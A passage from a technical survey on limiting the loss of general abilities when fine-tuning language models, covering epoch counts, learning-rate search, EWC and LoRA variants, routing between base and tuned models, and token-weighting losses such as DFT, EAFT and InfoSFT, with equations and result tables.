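In *Post-Training Science for Supervised Fine-Tuning*, O'Neill, Jayasekara and Partridge (2026) trained models separately for one, two, four and eight epochs on 5,000 examples from each of four commercial tasks. The loss of their 8B models on held-out task examples reached its minimum by about the second epoch and then rose in every case, but an automated judge rated the models' answers as good or better after eight epochs. Instruction following fell in about half the cases, most sharply when the task contained many instructions. The IFEval score of Qwen3-8B, trained on customer support, fell from 0.73 after two epochs to 0.34 after eight.

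Stopping after two epochs is therefore a sensible default for short answers, because it helps the model retain its general abilities. Validation loss also happened to favor two epochs in these experiments, but it was a poor guide to the quality of the answers. Where more task examples exist, training on them is better than making extra passes over the same ones. For the same total amount of training, replacing repeated passes over 5,000 examples with fresh examples lowered validation loss in all 12 comparisons, by 16% on average.

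The rate near the end of training also matters. O'Neill and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on customer support for eight epochs, once with a rate that decayed towards zero and once with a constant rate. Validation loss was almost the same, but IFEval ended at 0.39 with decay and 0.15 without. This seems to conflict with FINCH, which uses its highest rates last on the reasoning that low-loss steps are safe. A single run of each schedule is weak evidence, but it is a reason to test a final decay when using FINCH for many epochs.

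The worst forgetting in *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain* began early in training, so stopping early would not have prevented it. A learning rate that is too high may do the damage before the first epoch ends.

When the training data contains long worked reasoning, by contrast, general abilities can decline early in training and then recover. Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*, trained Qwen3-14B-Base on about 20,000 mathematics problems with long solutions. After one epoch, its scores on instruction following and open-ended answers were lower than before training. After eight, its score on IFEval, an instruction-following test, had risen from 64.2% to 68.9%, and its score on a coding test from 37.5% to 55.1%. The model's answers became much longer at first, then shortened as the scores recovered, so a sharp increase in answer length may mean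 that the scores have not yet recovered.

With the same number of steps, a model trained for eight passes over 2,500 examples scored 61.7% on a mathematics competition, while one trained for a single pass over 20,000 scored 48.0%. *Data Repetition Beats Data Scaling in Long-CoT Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports a similar advantage from repetition with only 200 examples and suggests stopping once the model has nearly memorised them, since the gains level off there. Both repeated and single-pass training caused some forgetting.

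The recovery is not guaranteed, and it may not happen in the models most people fine-tune. Ren and colleagues started from pretrained models that had not yet learned to follow instructions, so these models had less of that ability to lose than an instruction-tuned model. The IFEval score of one of them, InternLM2.5-20B, fell from 51.1% to 46.9%. Scores also dropped broadly, including on mathematics, after 16 epochs at a constant rate of 1e-4. *EvoLM* (2025) trained a one-billion-weight model for up to 32 epochs and found that scores on the kind of problem it was trained on levelled off at around eight epochs, while excess training could lower scores on other kinds.

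Theory also supports stopping early. In *A Theoretical Framework for LLM Fine-tuning Using Early Stopping for Non-random Initialization* (2026), the best stopping time comes early because the pretrained model is already close to the target, while errors from changes inside the network build up with every epoch. Nobody can compute that time directly for a real model, so the number of epochs still has to be chosen by testing.

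### Searching for a good setting

Those tests have to include general abilities. In *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain*, the settings with the best task score on chemistry questions gained 2.2 points more than the settings that best balanced gains against forgetting, but they also forgot 7.1 points more. The researchers looked for a warning sign that took less computation to check, but neither the task loss nor how far the weights had moved distinguished the runs that forgot badly from the others.

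Their search takes few runs. It starts with the smallest batch size, 16 in their case, and a list of learning rates in order:

1. Train at the middle rate. If the average loss on general tests exceeds 2 points, try lower rates, and otherwise try higher ones, halving the remaining list each time.
2. Among the runs so far, pick the one with the highest sum of task gain and change in general score.
3. Try the next larger batch size at that rate. If the sum improves, repeat the search there, and if not, stop.

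This took four runs per task instead of 21. It found the best setting on two of the three tasks and came within 2.7 points of it on the third. Three tests, covering general knowledge, mathematics and refusal of harmful requests, led to the same choices as the full panel of nine categories. The researchers picked these three using the chemistry task, and the same tests also worked for tool use and the bar exam.

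The list of learning rates to try should extend well below the rates that minimise task loss. O'Neill and colleagues found the lowest validation loss at about 3e-5 when training all the weights for one epoch, which is 30 times the rate that protected general abilities on MedCalc. A list from 1e-6 to 5e-5 covers both rates and the cap in FINCH. LoRA needs a separate list because the rate that minimised its loss was about 1e-3 for models with 0.6 to 32 billion weights.

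## Limiting which weights can change

A low learning rate makes each training step smaller, but thousands of small steps can still move the weights a long way, in directions determined only by the task data. The methods in this section restrict the weights directly. Some penalize moving a weight away from its base value, and others allow only changes of a certain size or in certain directions. The last group leaves the base model unchanged and uses the newly trained part only for task requests.

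### Penalising distance from the base weights

The simplest restriction adds the squared distance between the current weights θ and the base weights θ* to the task loss:

$$L_{\text{task}}(\theta) + \frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_i (\theta_i-\theta^*_i)^2$$

This L2 penalty needs only the base model and the task data. It pulls each weight back towards its base value, more strongly the further the weight has moved. In Prashant and colleagues' experiment on invented authors, it cut forgetting from 9.6 to 5.4 points. But it treats every weight alike, whether many abilities depend on that weight or it hardly matters.

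Elastic weight consolidation (EWC), which James Kirkpatrick and colleagues introduced in 2017, gives each weight its own importance F:

$$L_{\text{task}}(\theta) + \frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_i F_i\,(\theta_i-\theta^*_i)^2, \qquad F_i = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\text{old data}}\left[\left(\frac{\partial \ln p_{\theta}(y\mid x)}{\partial\theta_i}\right)^2\right]_{\theta=\theta^*}$$

If the task loss pushes two weights with the same constant force g, each moves a distance of g/(λF), where the penalty balances the push. A weight with 100 times the importance F therefore moves a hundredth as far.

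The formula comes from approximating the loss on old data near the base weights. The base model is close to a minimum of that loss, so the slope there is roughly zero and the loss rises with the square of the distance moved. F estimates how steeply this loss rises for each weight, so computing F requires old data. Gradients on the task data would instead show which weights need to move to learn the task.

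Sliwa, Schneider and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Forgetting in Low-Rank Adaptation*, found that a very small public sample can stand in for the old data. Their method, LaLoRA, applies the EWC penalty to a LoRA adapter, a small trainable addition to the frozen base weights. They fine-tuned Llama-3.2-3B on school mathematics and measured forgetting on three multiple-choice tests of common sense and science. To estimate importance, they used a single small batch from each of those three tests. The results are averages over three runs:

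| Method | Older tests (%) | Mathematics (%) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| LoRA, no penalty | 60.9 | 24.8 |
| LoRA, weak L2 penalty | 63.3 | 24.8 |
| LoRA, strong L2 penalty | 65.7 | 18.4 |
| LaLoRA, tuned for learning | 63.5 | 25.3 |
| LaLoRA, tuned for retention | 64.9 | 24.0 |

The weak L2 penalty regained 2.4 points without hurting task performance, and LaLoRA regained 4.0. More than half of LaLoRA's benefit thus came from penalising distance from the starting weights at all, which needs no outside data. The differences in mathematics are within the noise, except for the strong L2 penalty, which clearly held back learning.

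The comparison also favours LaLoRA somewhat, because the importance estimates were computed from the same tests used to measure forgetting. Estimates from one test still reduced forgetting on all three, so they carry over at least to similar material. Sliwa and colleagues suggest that developers publish importance estimates with their weights. Until they do, text sampled from the base model would be a natural substitute for the public sample.

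### LoRA

LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation, freezes a weight matrix W₀ and trains two thin matrices, B and A, whose product is added to it. For an input vector x, the output becomes

$$h = W_0x + BAx$$

If W₀ has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it holds 16.8 million numbers. With a rank r of 16, B has 16 columns and A has 16 rows, so together they hold 131,072 numbers, less than 1% as many as W₀. B starts at zero, so training begins from exactly the base model.

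The matrix A projects the input onto r directions, and B maps the result to a change in the layer's output. If an input has no component along those directions, the layer's output for it stays the same. Low rank therefore limits how many directions training can affect, but not which ones. If inputs from general text also have components along the affected directions, the model's answers on general text will change too.

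Dan Biderman and colleagues reported in *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less* (2024) that LoRA learned less than training all the weights but also forgot less. Reece Shuttleworth and colleagues found exceptions in 2025. Some training settings gave the weights strong new directions unlike any in the base model, and these directions caused the extra forgetting.

In 2026, Marek and colleagues found the opposite of Biderman's result. They pretrained a model with 205 million weights on general web text, then fine-tuned it on mathematical text. LoRA learned less than ordinary fine-tuning and forgot more. They ran each method once, all at a learning rate of 1e-5. O'Neill and colleagues found that LoRA's best learning rate was about 100 times higher on other models, which might explain why LoRA learned so little here, but not why it forgot more.

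Larger models give a mixed picture. Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *MemSFT*, trained Qwen3 models on three specialist datasets, covering biological sequences, seismic measurements and Chinese law. They compared ordinary SFT with LoRA at rank 8. These are the changes in the average score on five general tests, in points:

| Task | Model size (billion weights) | SFT | LoRA |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
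| Biology | 8 | −13.5 | −17.1 |
| Biology | 14 | −31.4 | −9.6 |
| Biology | 32 | −25.6 | −3.7 |
| Geoscience | 8 | −24.0 | −12.8 |
| Geoscience | 14 | −25.1 | −8.6 |
| Geoscience | 32 | −21.7 | −7.0 |
| Law | 14 | −10.3 | −13.5 |

LoRA forgot less than SFT in five of the seven cases, often by a wide margin, but it still forgot a lot. On biology it learned less than SFT at every model size, and with the smallest model it also forgot more. On law it forgot more after one epoch than SFT did after three. It forgot less with larger models, perhaps because rank 8 is a smaller share of a larger matrix's full rank.

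The amount LoRA forgets also depends on the task. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used LoRA to adapt the same model separately to eight tasks in *Stability-Plasticity Balance via Singular-Vector Selection in LLM Continual Learning*. The drop in GSM8K performance differed markedly from task to task, so the test panel is still necessary even with a low rank.

### When LoRA's advantage disappears

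Marchetta, Alessandroni and colleagues (2026), in *A Dynamical Theory of LoRA in Continual Learning*, worked out mathematically when LoRA protects old abilities. They studied a network with one hidden layer that learns an old task by ordinary training and a new one through LoRA. Each task depends on a few feature directions in the input. If J_k holds the frozen input weights of hidden unit k, w_m is a feature of the old task and a_i is row i of A, then the unit's alignment with the old feature after fine-tuning is

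$$J_k\cdot w_m \;+\; c\sum_i B_{ki}\,(a_i\cdot w_m)$$

for a constant c. LoRA freezes the first term. The sum is the disturbance, and it is certain to vanish only if A's directions avoid the old features. Low rank does nothing to ensure that.

In their equations, LoRA forgot less than full fine-tuning if the hidden units had not yet each specialised in one feature of the old task. Once they had specialised, LoRA reused them for the new task and forgot as much as full fine-tuning. Raising the rank improved performance on the new task only until the rank matched the number of features in that task, which was five in their example. Forgetting kept growing as the rank rose further, which is a reason to use the lowest rank that reaches the required task score.

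The methods ranked in the same order on small image networks, with LoRA forgetting less than full fine-tuning. The researchers did not test language models, and it is unclear whether the units of a pretrained language model count as specialised in this sense.

Freezing the hidden units that the old task relied on most also reduced forgetting, whether or not the units had specialised, and with both full fine-tuning and LoRA. Freezing random units or the least important ones left much more forgetting. At least in this model, forgetting depends on which parts of the network an update changes.

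### Confining updates to little-used directions

Orthogonal subspace fine-tuning (OSFT) applies this idea to language models without first identifying important units. Its starting point is the singular value decomposition, which writes any weight matrix as a sum of simple parts:

$$W=\sum_i \sigma_i\,u_i v_i^\top$$

Each part reads the input along the direction v, multiplies the result by a strength σ, and writes it out along the direction u. OSFT treats the strongest parts as the ones that hold the model's existing abilities. With U and V as matrices whose columns are the directions of these protected parts, it replaces the gradient G at each step by

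$$G - UU^\top G\,VV^\top$$

*Sculpting Subspaces* (Nayak, Killamsetty and colleagues, 2025) justifies this with the same approximation that underlies EWC. Ideally, training would block updates in the directions where the loss on old data rises most steeply, but finding them takes too much computation for a large model. The paper cites evidence that the strongest parts of the weight matrices roughly match those directions. It also reports that removing the weakest parts from pretrained models caused almost no drop in performance.

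That test shows that the weak parts do little as they stand, but not that strengthening them is safe. If general text often has a component along some direction v, strengthening the part for v from near zero will change the model's answers on that text.

The formula also blocks less than it seems to, because it removes only changes that both read from a protected direction and write to one. A change can still read from a protected direction and write somewhere else. With half the directions of a square matrix protected, the formula blocks only a quarter of the possible changes, and with 90% protected it blocks 81%.

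The 2025 experiments trained Llama-2-7B-Chat, a 2023 model, on eight tasks in sequence. The model then averaged 48.4% on those tasks with OSFT, 23.0% with ordinary fine-tuning and 41.3% with O-LoRA, a LoRA variant that keeps the updates for different tasks at right angles. With OSFT, its MMLU score rose slightly, from 46.6% to 47.7%, but its scores fell from 26.1% to 7.7% on school mathematics and from 40.2% to 34.2% on BIG-Bench Hard. Nayak and colleagues describe the forgetting as near-negligible, which is inconsistent with a 70% fall in the mathematics score. Training on one narrow task may do less harm than training on eight in sequence.

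OSFT, as Nayak and colleagues describe it, also needs some old data. They protect more directions in layers whose outputs resemble their inputs, and they measure that resemblance on data from the previous task. Someone with only task data could protect the same share of directions in every layer, but Nayak and colleagues report that performance drops sharply when that share is wrong. The method is called OSFT in the version published at ICLR 2026.

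Wang, Zhang and colleagues address the weakness in the reasoning about weak parts. If an update changes a matrix by ΔW, they measure its cost as the average change in the layer's output on old inputs:

$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\text{old}}\,\lVert \Delta W x\rVert^2$$

An update does little harm to general abilities only if old inputs rarely point along the directions that the update reads. SVC estimates this harm from unlabelled public text and the benefit from gradients on the task data, then trains the directions with a good balance of harm and benefit. In the paper's tests on four model families and eight tasks, SVC preserved general abilities better than other methods that train only a small share of the parameters. It never trains on the public text but does need some, so it falls just outside the task-data-only setting.

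Singular value fine-tuning is a stricter option that needs no outside text. It keeps all the directions fixed and trains only the strengths σ. In the same study, GSM8K scores stayed much steadier across the eight tasks than with LoRA, but the model learned the tasks less well.

### Choosing LoRA entries by gradient size

Another way to narrow an update is to train only some of the weights in a LoRA adapter. A common rule picks the weights with the largest gradients on a small calibration set. *Static Gradient Attribution Underperforms a Density-Matched Random Mask on Loss-Based Forgetting* (Sun, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) compared this rule with picking weights at random.

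The gradient with respect to A is proportional to B⊤ times the gradient with respect to the full weight matrix, and B starts at zero, so every entry of A initially has a gradient of zero. The gradient rule can therefore pick only entries of B, while ordinary random selection draws from both matrices. To make the comparison fair, Sun and colleagues had each method pick 10% of B's entries, or 1.65 million. LaLoRA estimates importance before training, so its estimates are also zero throughout A and its penalty acts only on B.

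In one experiment, Qwen2.5-3B was trained on code, medicine, law, mathematics and creative writing in turn, with 500 examples each. By the end, the average loss on the four earlier tasks had risen by 0.294 when the weights allowed to change were chosen at random, and by 0.449 when they were chosen by a gradient-based rule. Random choice did better in all seven repetitions. About 80% of the gap between the two methods came from the medical task.

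Part of the random choice's advantage arose because the model learned each task a little less well, leaving less to forget. This doesn't explain all of it, because the random choice also gave a lower final loss on the earlier tasks in six of the seven repetitions. Accuracy on the two multiple-choice tasks did not differ reliably. It averaged 0.9 points higher with the gradient rule, with a 95% interval from 2.9 points in favour of the random choice to 4.8 in favour of the gradient rule.

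EWC's reasoning would predict the result on loss. The gradient rule trains the entries with the largest gradients, and because the calibration set consisted of general instructions, those are the entries that EWC would rate as most important and hold still. The experiment measured forgetting of earlier tasks in a sequence, not of the base model's abilities, but it gives no reason to calculate gradients when entries can be chosen at random without them.

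### Leaving the base model intact

All the methods so far produce one set of weights for both the task and everything else. The alternative is to keep the base model and apply the trained changes only when they are needed. With LoRA, this means storing B and A separately and adding their product only for task requests. All other requests go to the unchanged base model, so nothing is forgotten there. If the software already knows which requests belong to the task, as with a form that only classifies products, the main overhead is storing the adapter. Task requests still use the adapted model, so if the adapter damages instruction following, they will be affected.

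When task requests and general requests arrive mixed together, something has to tell them apart. MemSFT does this for each token. Wang, Shi and colleagues train a separate model with eight billion weights, the memory, on the task data. Its training targets combine the recorded answers with the tokens that followed similar contexts elsewhere in the data. At each position, a small network called the router sets a share λ between 0 and 1, and the output is

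$$p = (1-\lambda)\,p_{\text{base}} + \lambda\,p_{\text{memory}}$$

On biology, the 14-billion-weight Qwen3 model scored 42.9 with MemSFT and 41.2 with SFT, compared with 6.6 before training. Its general average rose by 0.4 points with MemSFT but fell by 31.4 with SFT. Across all three specialist datasets and every Qwen3 model, MemSFT changed the general average by between −0.1 and +0.6 points.

These results depend on the router. When Wang, Shi and colleagues replaced it with a constant share of 0.7, the general average fell from 83.6 to 44.3 and the biology score reached only 29.7. They trained the router on a mixture of task data and general instructions, so MemSFT needs some general data, although the memory does not.

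MemSFT also runs both models for every token. With an eight-billion-weight base model, this roughly doubles the computation and the space needed for weights. Models with the same vocabulary can share one memory, which reduces the computation needed for training. For four Qwen3 models, Wang, Shi and colleagues estimate that this takes 22% of the computation of fine-tuning each one separately. For a single eight-billion-weight model, training the memory takes as much computation as SFT.

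*CPR for LLMs* (Ki, Nam and colleagues, 2026) introduces critical-point routing (CPR), which combines the base model with an ordinary fine-tuned copy, using a router trained without general data. Both models predict each token of the training answers, and the router learns to recognise positions where only the fine-tuned model's top choice is correct. In use, the router's output is averaged over recent tokens to prevent rapid fluctuations. The base model predicts the token when this average is low, the fine-tuned model predicts it when the average is high, and their predictions are blended for values in between.

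After fine-tuning on school mathematics, Llama-3.1-8B gained 16.6 points on three mathematics tests and lost 14.5 on three general ones. CPR gained 22.1 and lost 0.5. CPR used the fine-tuned model for about a third of tokens, but it has to keep both models in memory, and answers took 1.40 to 1.44 times as long as with the fine-tuned model alone.

Averages over related tests hide some of the router's errors. Ki and colleagues trained Gemma3-4B on PubMedQA, a set of questions about medical research, on which the fine-tuned model scored 75.7% and CPR only 66.8%. The loss was larger when they paired Llama-3.1-8B with a stronger mathematics model that others had trained. That model averaged 85.4% on the mathematics tests by itself, but CPR reached only 73.0% because the router left too much to the base model. A likely reason is that the base model can often predict the next token of a correct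 solution already under way, but cannot write the whole solution itself.

Routing whole requests did worse in their tests. They used RouteLLM, a published router trained on people's preferences between a strong and a weak model. With Gemma3-4B, it sent most general questions to the mathematics model, which lowered the score on the general tests by 6.3 points. It sent most medical questions to the base model, so the medical score rose by only 2.9 of the 11.9 points available. RouteLLM was not trained to recognise either task, so a router trained to do so would probably do better.

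*SFT-as-Context Mitigates Forgetting in Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) describes a method in which the fine-tuned model answers every request, and the base model then writes the final answer with that reply in its context. The method needs no router or extra training. Over 19 pairs of models and 11 benchmarks, it kept 92.0% of the gains from fine-tuning on average and recovered 94.2% of the loss in general ability. However, it must generate two full answers for every request, and the user sees nothing until the first one is complete.

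## Giving some training tokens more weight than others

Hard tokens, to which the model gives low probability, cause the largest updates in SFT. A low learning rate shrinks those updates along with all the others, and FINCH shrinks the update for a whole batch when its loss is high. Several methods instead change how much each token counts within a batch, by multiplying its loss by a weight w:

$$L=-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{t=1}^{N} w_t\,\ln p_t$$

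Here N is the number of answer tokens and p is the probability the model gives to the demonstrated token. Ordinary SFT sets every weight to 1. Most of the other rules calculate the weights from the model's predictions, so they need only the base model and the task data.

Most of these methods recalculate a token's weight from its probability p as training goes on, and the gradient calculation has to treat that weight as a constant. Otherwise training could lower the loss by making a hard token even less likely. With a weight of p, for example, the loss is −p ln p, which is 0.15 when p is 0.05 and falls to zero as p falls to zero.

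### Weights that fall with difficulty

FLOW, a method by Sanyal and colleagues, weights whole examples. Before training, they record the base model's loss ℓ on each example and set the example's weight to exp(−ℓ/τ), where τ is the median of those losses. An example with half the median loss gets a weight of 0.61, one at the median gets 0.37, and one with three times the median gets 0.05. The weights stay fixed during training.

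The formula comes from a small balancing problem. Among all sets of weights that sum to one, these minimise

$$\sum_i w_i\,\ell_i+\tau\sum_i w_i\ln w_i$$

up to a constant factor. The first sum is smallest when the easiest example gets all the weight, and the second when every example gets the same weight, so a larger τ gives more even weights. When Sanyal and colleagues fine-tuned Gemma 2 2B, a 2024 model, on mathematics, FLOW scored 0.8% lower than SFT on GSM8K and kept 5.4% more accuracy on the datasets that stood for its pretraining.

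Giving each example a single weight is coarse, because a mostly easy answer can contain a few very hard tokens. *Mitigating Forgetting in LLM Fine-Tuning via Low-Perplexity Token Learning* (2025) introduces selective token masking, which drops individual tokens whose perplexity is above a threshold. A token's perplexity is the inverse of its probability, so a threshold of 10 would drop every token with a probability below 0.1. Masking reproduced the gains that other methods get by training on answers the model wrote itself, which suggests that such answers help mainly because they contain few hard tokens.

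In 2025, Yongliang Wu and colleagues proposed dynamic fine-tuning (DFT), which sets the weight to p. The idea comes from reinforcement learning. The SFT gradient equals an average over answers sampled from the model, in which the demonstrated answer has a reward of 1/p and every other answer has a reward of 0. A demonstrated answer with a probability of 0.001 therefore has a reward of 1,000. Multiplying the loss by p cancels this factor, so the reward is 1 for every demonstrated answer. In practice, DFT applies the same rule to each token.

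Token-adaptive loss reweighting (TALR), from Lin and colleagues, generalises this rule:

$$w_t=\max\!\big(p_t^{1/\tau},\;w_{\min}\big)$$

It solves the same balancing problem as FLOW, but for tokens and with the current model's losses. At τ = 1 it equals DFT, except that the floor w_min keeps some weight on even the hardest tokens. A smaller τ reduces the weight of hard tokens more. Lin and colleagues recalculate τ for every batch as the median of the average token losses, so τ falls as the model learns. The survey *Supervised Fine-Tuning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (2026) gives a version in which the weights in a batch sum to one, but Lin and colleagues trained with the formula above.

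They compared these methods on MedCalc, the task of calculating clinical scores, at two learning rates. The scores below are percentages, averaged over three small models:

| Method | Task, rate 1e-6 | General, rate 1e-6 | Task, rate 5e-6 | General, rate 5e-6 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SFT | 53.4 | 69.2 | 55.8 | 38.1 |
| FLOW | 46.9 | 69.2 | 55.3 | 45.0 |
| TALR | 50.1 | 71.7 | 54.2 | 50.2 |

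At the higher learning rate, TALR kept 12 points more general ability than SFT and scored less than 2 points lower on the task. But SFT at the lower rate kept 19 points more general ability than TALR at the higher rate, with almost the same task score. At the lower rate, TALR gained 2.5 points of general ability over SFT but lost 3.3 on the task, while FLOW only lowered the task score. It therefore makes sense to lower the learning rate before trying any of these token-weighting methods.

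### EAFT

A model can give a token low probability because it is unsure what comes next, or because it is sure of something else. Diao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Entropy-Adaptive Fine-Tuning*, call the case where a sure model is contradicted by the data a confident conflict, and they blame these conflicts for most forgetting. Probability alone can't distinguish the two cases, so their method, EAFT, uses entropy, which is near zero when one token has almost all the probability and high when many tokens are about equally likely:

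$$w_t=\frac{H_t}{\ln 20},\qquad H_t=-\sum_{v\in\text{top }20}p_t(v)\ln p_t(v)$$

The sum covers only the 20 most likely tokens, which saves memory, and the result has a 0.999 correlation with the entropy over the full vocabulary. Dividing by ln 20 keeps the weight between 0 and 1.

Suppose the demonstrated token has a probability of 0.05. If one other token has the remaining 0.95, the EAFT weight is 0.07. If 19 other tokens have 0.05 each, the weight is 1. The DFT weight is 0.05 in both cases.

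In a pilot experiment, Diao and colleagues dropped the tokens that were in the lowest 15% for both probability and entropy, and forgetting nearly disappeared on their tests. That alone does not show that entropy matters, since the dropped tokens also had low probabilities. The comparison with DFT and TALR is better evidence. They trained three instruction-tuned models on 19,000 mathematics problems with correct answers from a much larger Qwen3 model, and averaged three runs. The table gives the average score on three mathematics tests and the change, in points, in the average of three general tests (MMLU, IFEval and CLUEWSC, a Chinese test of what pronouns refer to):

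| Method | Qwen3-4B maths | General | Qwen2.5-32B maths | General | GLM4-9B maths | General |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before training | 68.3 | | 43.8 | | 34.5 | |
| SFT | 69.4 | −4.6 | 66.5 | −3.2 | 40.1 | −6.0 |
| FLOW | 69.2 | −2.0 | 65.4 | −2.4 | 40.4 | −5.2 |
| DFT | 63.5 | −3.0 | 55.3 | −4.1 | 36.4 | −8.4 |
| TALR | 64.4 | −4.9 | 59.5 | −4.9 | 40.0 | −5.1 |
| EAFT | 69.3 | −1.0 | 65.5 | −1.1 | 39.4 | −3.9 |

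EAFT forgot the least on all three models and learned nearly as much as SFT. DFT and TALR usually learned less than SFT, and each forgot more than SFT on two of the three models. Reducing the weight of every hard token therefore doesn't reliably protect general abilities.

The declines again varied widely between benchmarks. With SFT, Qwen3-4B's average decline came mostly from CLUEWSC, where its score fell by 10.7 points, compared with 0.6 on MMLU. GLM4-9B's MMLU score fell by 12.9 points with SFT and still by 9.4 with EAFT.

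Diao and colleagues also compared EAFT and SFT on medical questions, with a reasoning version of Qwen3-4B, and on tool use, with the same Qwen3-4B model as in the table. EAFT cut the loss of general ability from 4.8 to 1.6 points after medical training and from 6.3 to 3.6 after tool-use training. But SFT gained only about one point on each task, as it did on mathematics with Qwen3-4B, which is too little to tell whether EAFT slows learning. The 32-billion-weight model is a better test, since it gained 22.7 points with SFT and 21.7 with EAFT.

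### InfoSFT

Sabbaghi, Pappas and colleagues (2026), in *InfoSFT*, start from the fact that a prompt usually has many good answers, of which the task data records one. Training should therefore raise that answer's probability to whatever an expert would give it, and no further. If r is the expert's probability and p is the model's, their derivation goes as follows:

1. Consider one update that gives the recorded answer a reward u and penalises KL divergence from the model before the update. The answer's new probability is then pe^u / (pe^u + 1 − p).
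2. The updated model is closest to the expert's distribution when this new probability equals r. That requires u = logit(r) − logit(p), where logit(p) means ln(p/(1−p)), the logarithm of the odds.
3. Turning a reward into a loss weight means multiplying by p, for the same reason as in DFT.
4. Nobody knows r for each answer, so they replace it with a constant. On questions that several models answered themselves, the average token probability was between 0.905 and 0.936, and a search over nearby values settled on 0.93.

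They apply the result to each token:

$$w_t=p_t\,\big[\operatorname{logit}(0.93)-\operatorname{logit}(p_t)\big]_+$$

The plus sign means that negative values become zero. Without it, training would push down very predictable words such as "is" and "of", and the model would write less fluently. Here are the weights for four probabilities, with TALR at τ = 0.5 and no floor:

| p | SFT | DFT | TALR | InfoSFT |
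| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.001 | 1 | 0.001 | 0.000001 | 0.01 |
| 0.05 | 1 | 0.05 | 0.0025 | 0.28 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 1.29 |
| 0.95 | 1 | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0 |

The push on the demonstrated token's logit is the token's weight times 1 − p, where p is the probability the model gives that token. With SFT, a token at p = 0.001 gets twice the push of a token at p = 0.5. With DFT it gets about 1/250 of the push of a token at p = 0.5, and with InfoSFT about 1/68. InfoSFT still gives very little weight to the hardest tokens, but it gives much more weight than DFT to tokens around p = 0.05.

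Sabbaghi and colleagues also prove that InfoSFT gets closer to the expert's distribution than SFT or DFT for the same drift. The proof assumes that a token's probability p is never above about 0.13. Lin and colleagues found that most tokens in task data have probabilities near 1, so the proof does not cover ordinary training data. The evidence for InfoSFT on such data is therefore its experimental results.

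They tested forgetting by fine-tuning Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 2,700 chemistry questions (Science Q&A) and on 4,000 examples of calling software tools (Tool Use). They trained each method for one and two epochs at five learning rates from 1e-6 to 1e-5, and left out the highest rate for Tool Use. General ability is the average of IFEval, MATH-500 and HumanEval. The table gives the best task score among the runs that kept this average at or above a given level:

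| Task | General average at least | SFT | DFT | InfoSFT |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Science Q&A | 76 | 55.2 | 56.0 | 64.9 |
| Science Q&A | 74 | 65.9 | 62.7 | 69.0 |
| Science Q&A | 72 | 69.6 | 63.1 | 70.0 |
| Tool Use | 75 | 66.0 | 66.0 | 67.0 |
| Tool Use | 67 | 69.2 | 67.0 | 68.0 |

On the chemistry questions, InfoSFT scored almost 10 points higher than SFT under the strictest limit, but barely higher under the loosest. Across all ten runs, the two methods had the same average task score, about 62%, and InfoSFT kept an average of 1.3 points more general ability. Taking the best of several runs exaggerates small differences, and the scores are noisy. For example, at a learning rate of 2e-6, a second epoch lowered DFT's chemistry score from 56.0% to 53.7%.

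The Tool Use result is weaker. The scores move in steps of about one point, so the test probably has around 100 questions. The best and worst of all 24 runs differ by only about eight questions. InfoSFT and DFT kept slightly more general ability than SFT at low learning rates, but the task scores are too close to rank the methods.

InfoSFT also helped models learn mathematics. After one epoch on 100,000 worked solutions, Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored 53.4% on MATH-500 with SFT, 65.4% with DFT and 69.7% with InfoSFT. Llama-3.1-8B scored 24.0% with SFT, 15.5% with DFT and 27.8% with InfoSFT.

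### When the hard tokens are what the model has to learn

These methods reduce the weight of hard tokens on the assumption that many of them are noise, or one of several equally good ways to phrase an answer. But a hard token can be the main thing the model needs to learn. On MedCalc, Lin and colleagues found that the models already predicted most tokens confidently, yet did badly on the task. A few hard tokens, such as the number in a conversion factor for opioid doses, probably explain the poor results.

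Training on easier tokens can help a model learn some of the harder ones. Lin and colleagues trained a model only on tokens with a probability above 0.2, and the share of tokens above that level grew from the first epoch to the second. This probably works for steps that follow from the context, but is less likely to work for a conversion factor, which the model can't work out from the surrounding text.

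Sabbaghi and colleagues found a clear example in their own experiments. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 70,000 mathematics solutions from DeepSeek-R1, which put the reasoning between special markers that the base model almost never writes. They tested it on problems from two American school competitions, the AMC and the harder AIME. The table shows the percentage of answers that were correct and the percentage of problems with at least one correct answer in eight tries:

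| Training | AIME, one answer | AIME, eight tries | AMC, one answer | AMC, eight tries |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 16.3 | 33.3 | 43.7 | 70.5 |
| SFT, two epochs | 20.0 | 43.3 | 52.4 | 80.7 |
| DFT | 8.8 | 16.7 | 38.1 | 62.7 |
| InfoSFT | 13.8 | 26.7 | 47.5 | 73.5 |
| SFT, then DFT | 12.5 | 30.0 | 33.6 | 59.0 |
| SFT, then InfoSFT | 20.8 | 50.0 | 50.9 | 76.4 |

With InfoSFT alone, the model never learned the markers and wrote much shorter answers. One epoch of SFT made the markers likely enough for InfoSFT to work in the second epoch, and this combination gave the best AIME scores. However, it beat two epochs of SFT by only two of the 30 AIME problems (50.0% against 43.3%), and two epochs of SFT did better on the larger AMC set.

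EAFT has a similar weakness. When Diao and colleagues dropped the 15% of tokens with the lowest entropy instead of gradually reducing their weight, Qwen3-4B's mathematics score fell from 69.3 to 65.6, below its score before training. They also warn against using EAFT to correct outdated facts, because it protects the base model's confident predictions even when they are wrong.

Before choosing a rule, it helps to run the base model over some of the task data and look at the tokens with the lowest probabilities. If they are mostly alternative phrasings, reducing their weight probably does little harm. If they are names, numbers or parts of a required format, SFT at a low learning rate is safer, at least for the first epoch.

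### Weighting by role instead of difficulty

Several papers from autumn 2026 question whether a token's probability is the right basis for its weight at all. Heimann and Jacob (2026), in *Group-Balanced Supervised Fine-Tuning for Knowledge-Intensive Domains*, group tokens by their role in the answer. In their dataset of questions about housing law, citations take up 81% of the loss weight and the actual answers only 5%. They average the loss within each of K groups and then average over the groups:

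$$L=\frac{1}{K}\sum_{c=1}^{K}\frac{1}{n_c}\sum_{t\in c}-\ln p_t$$

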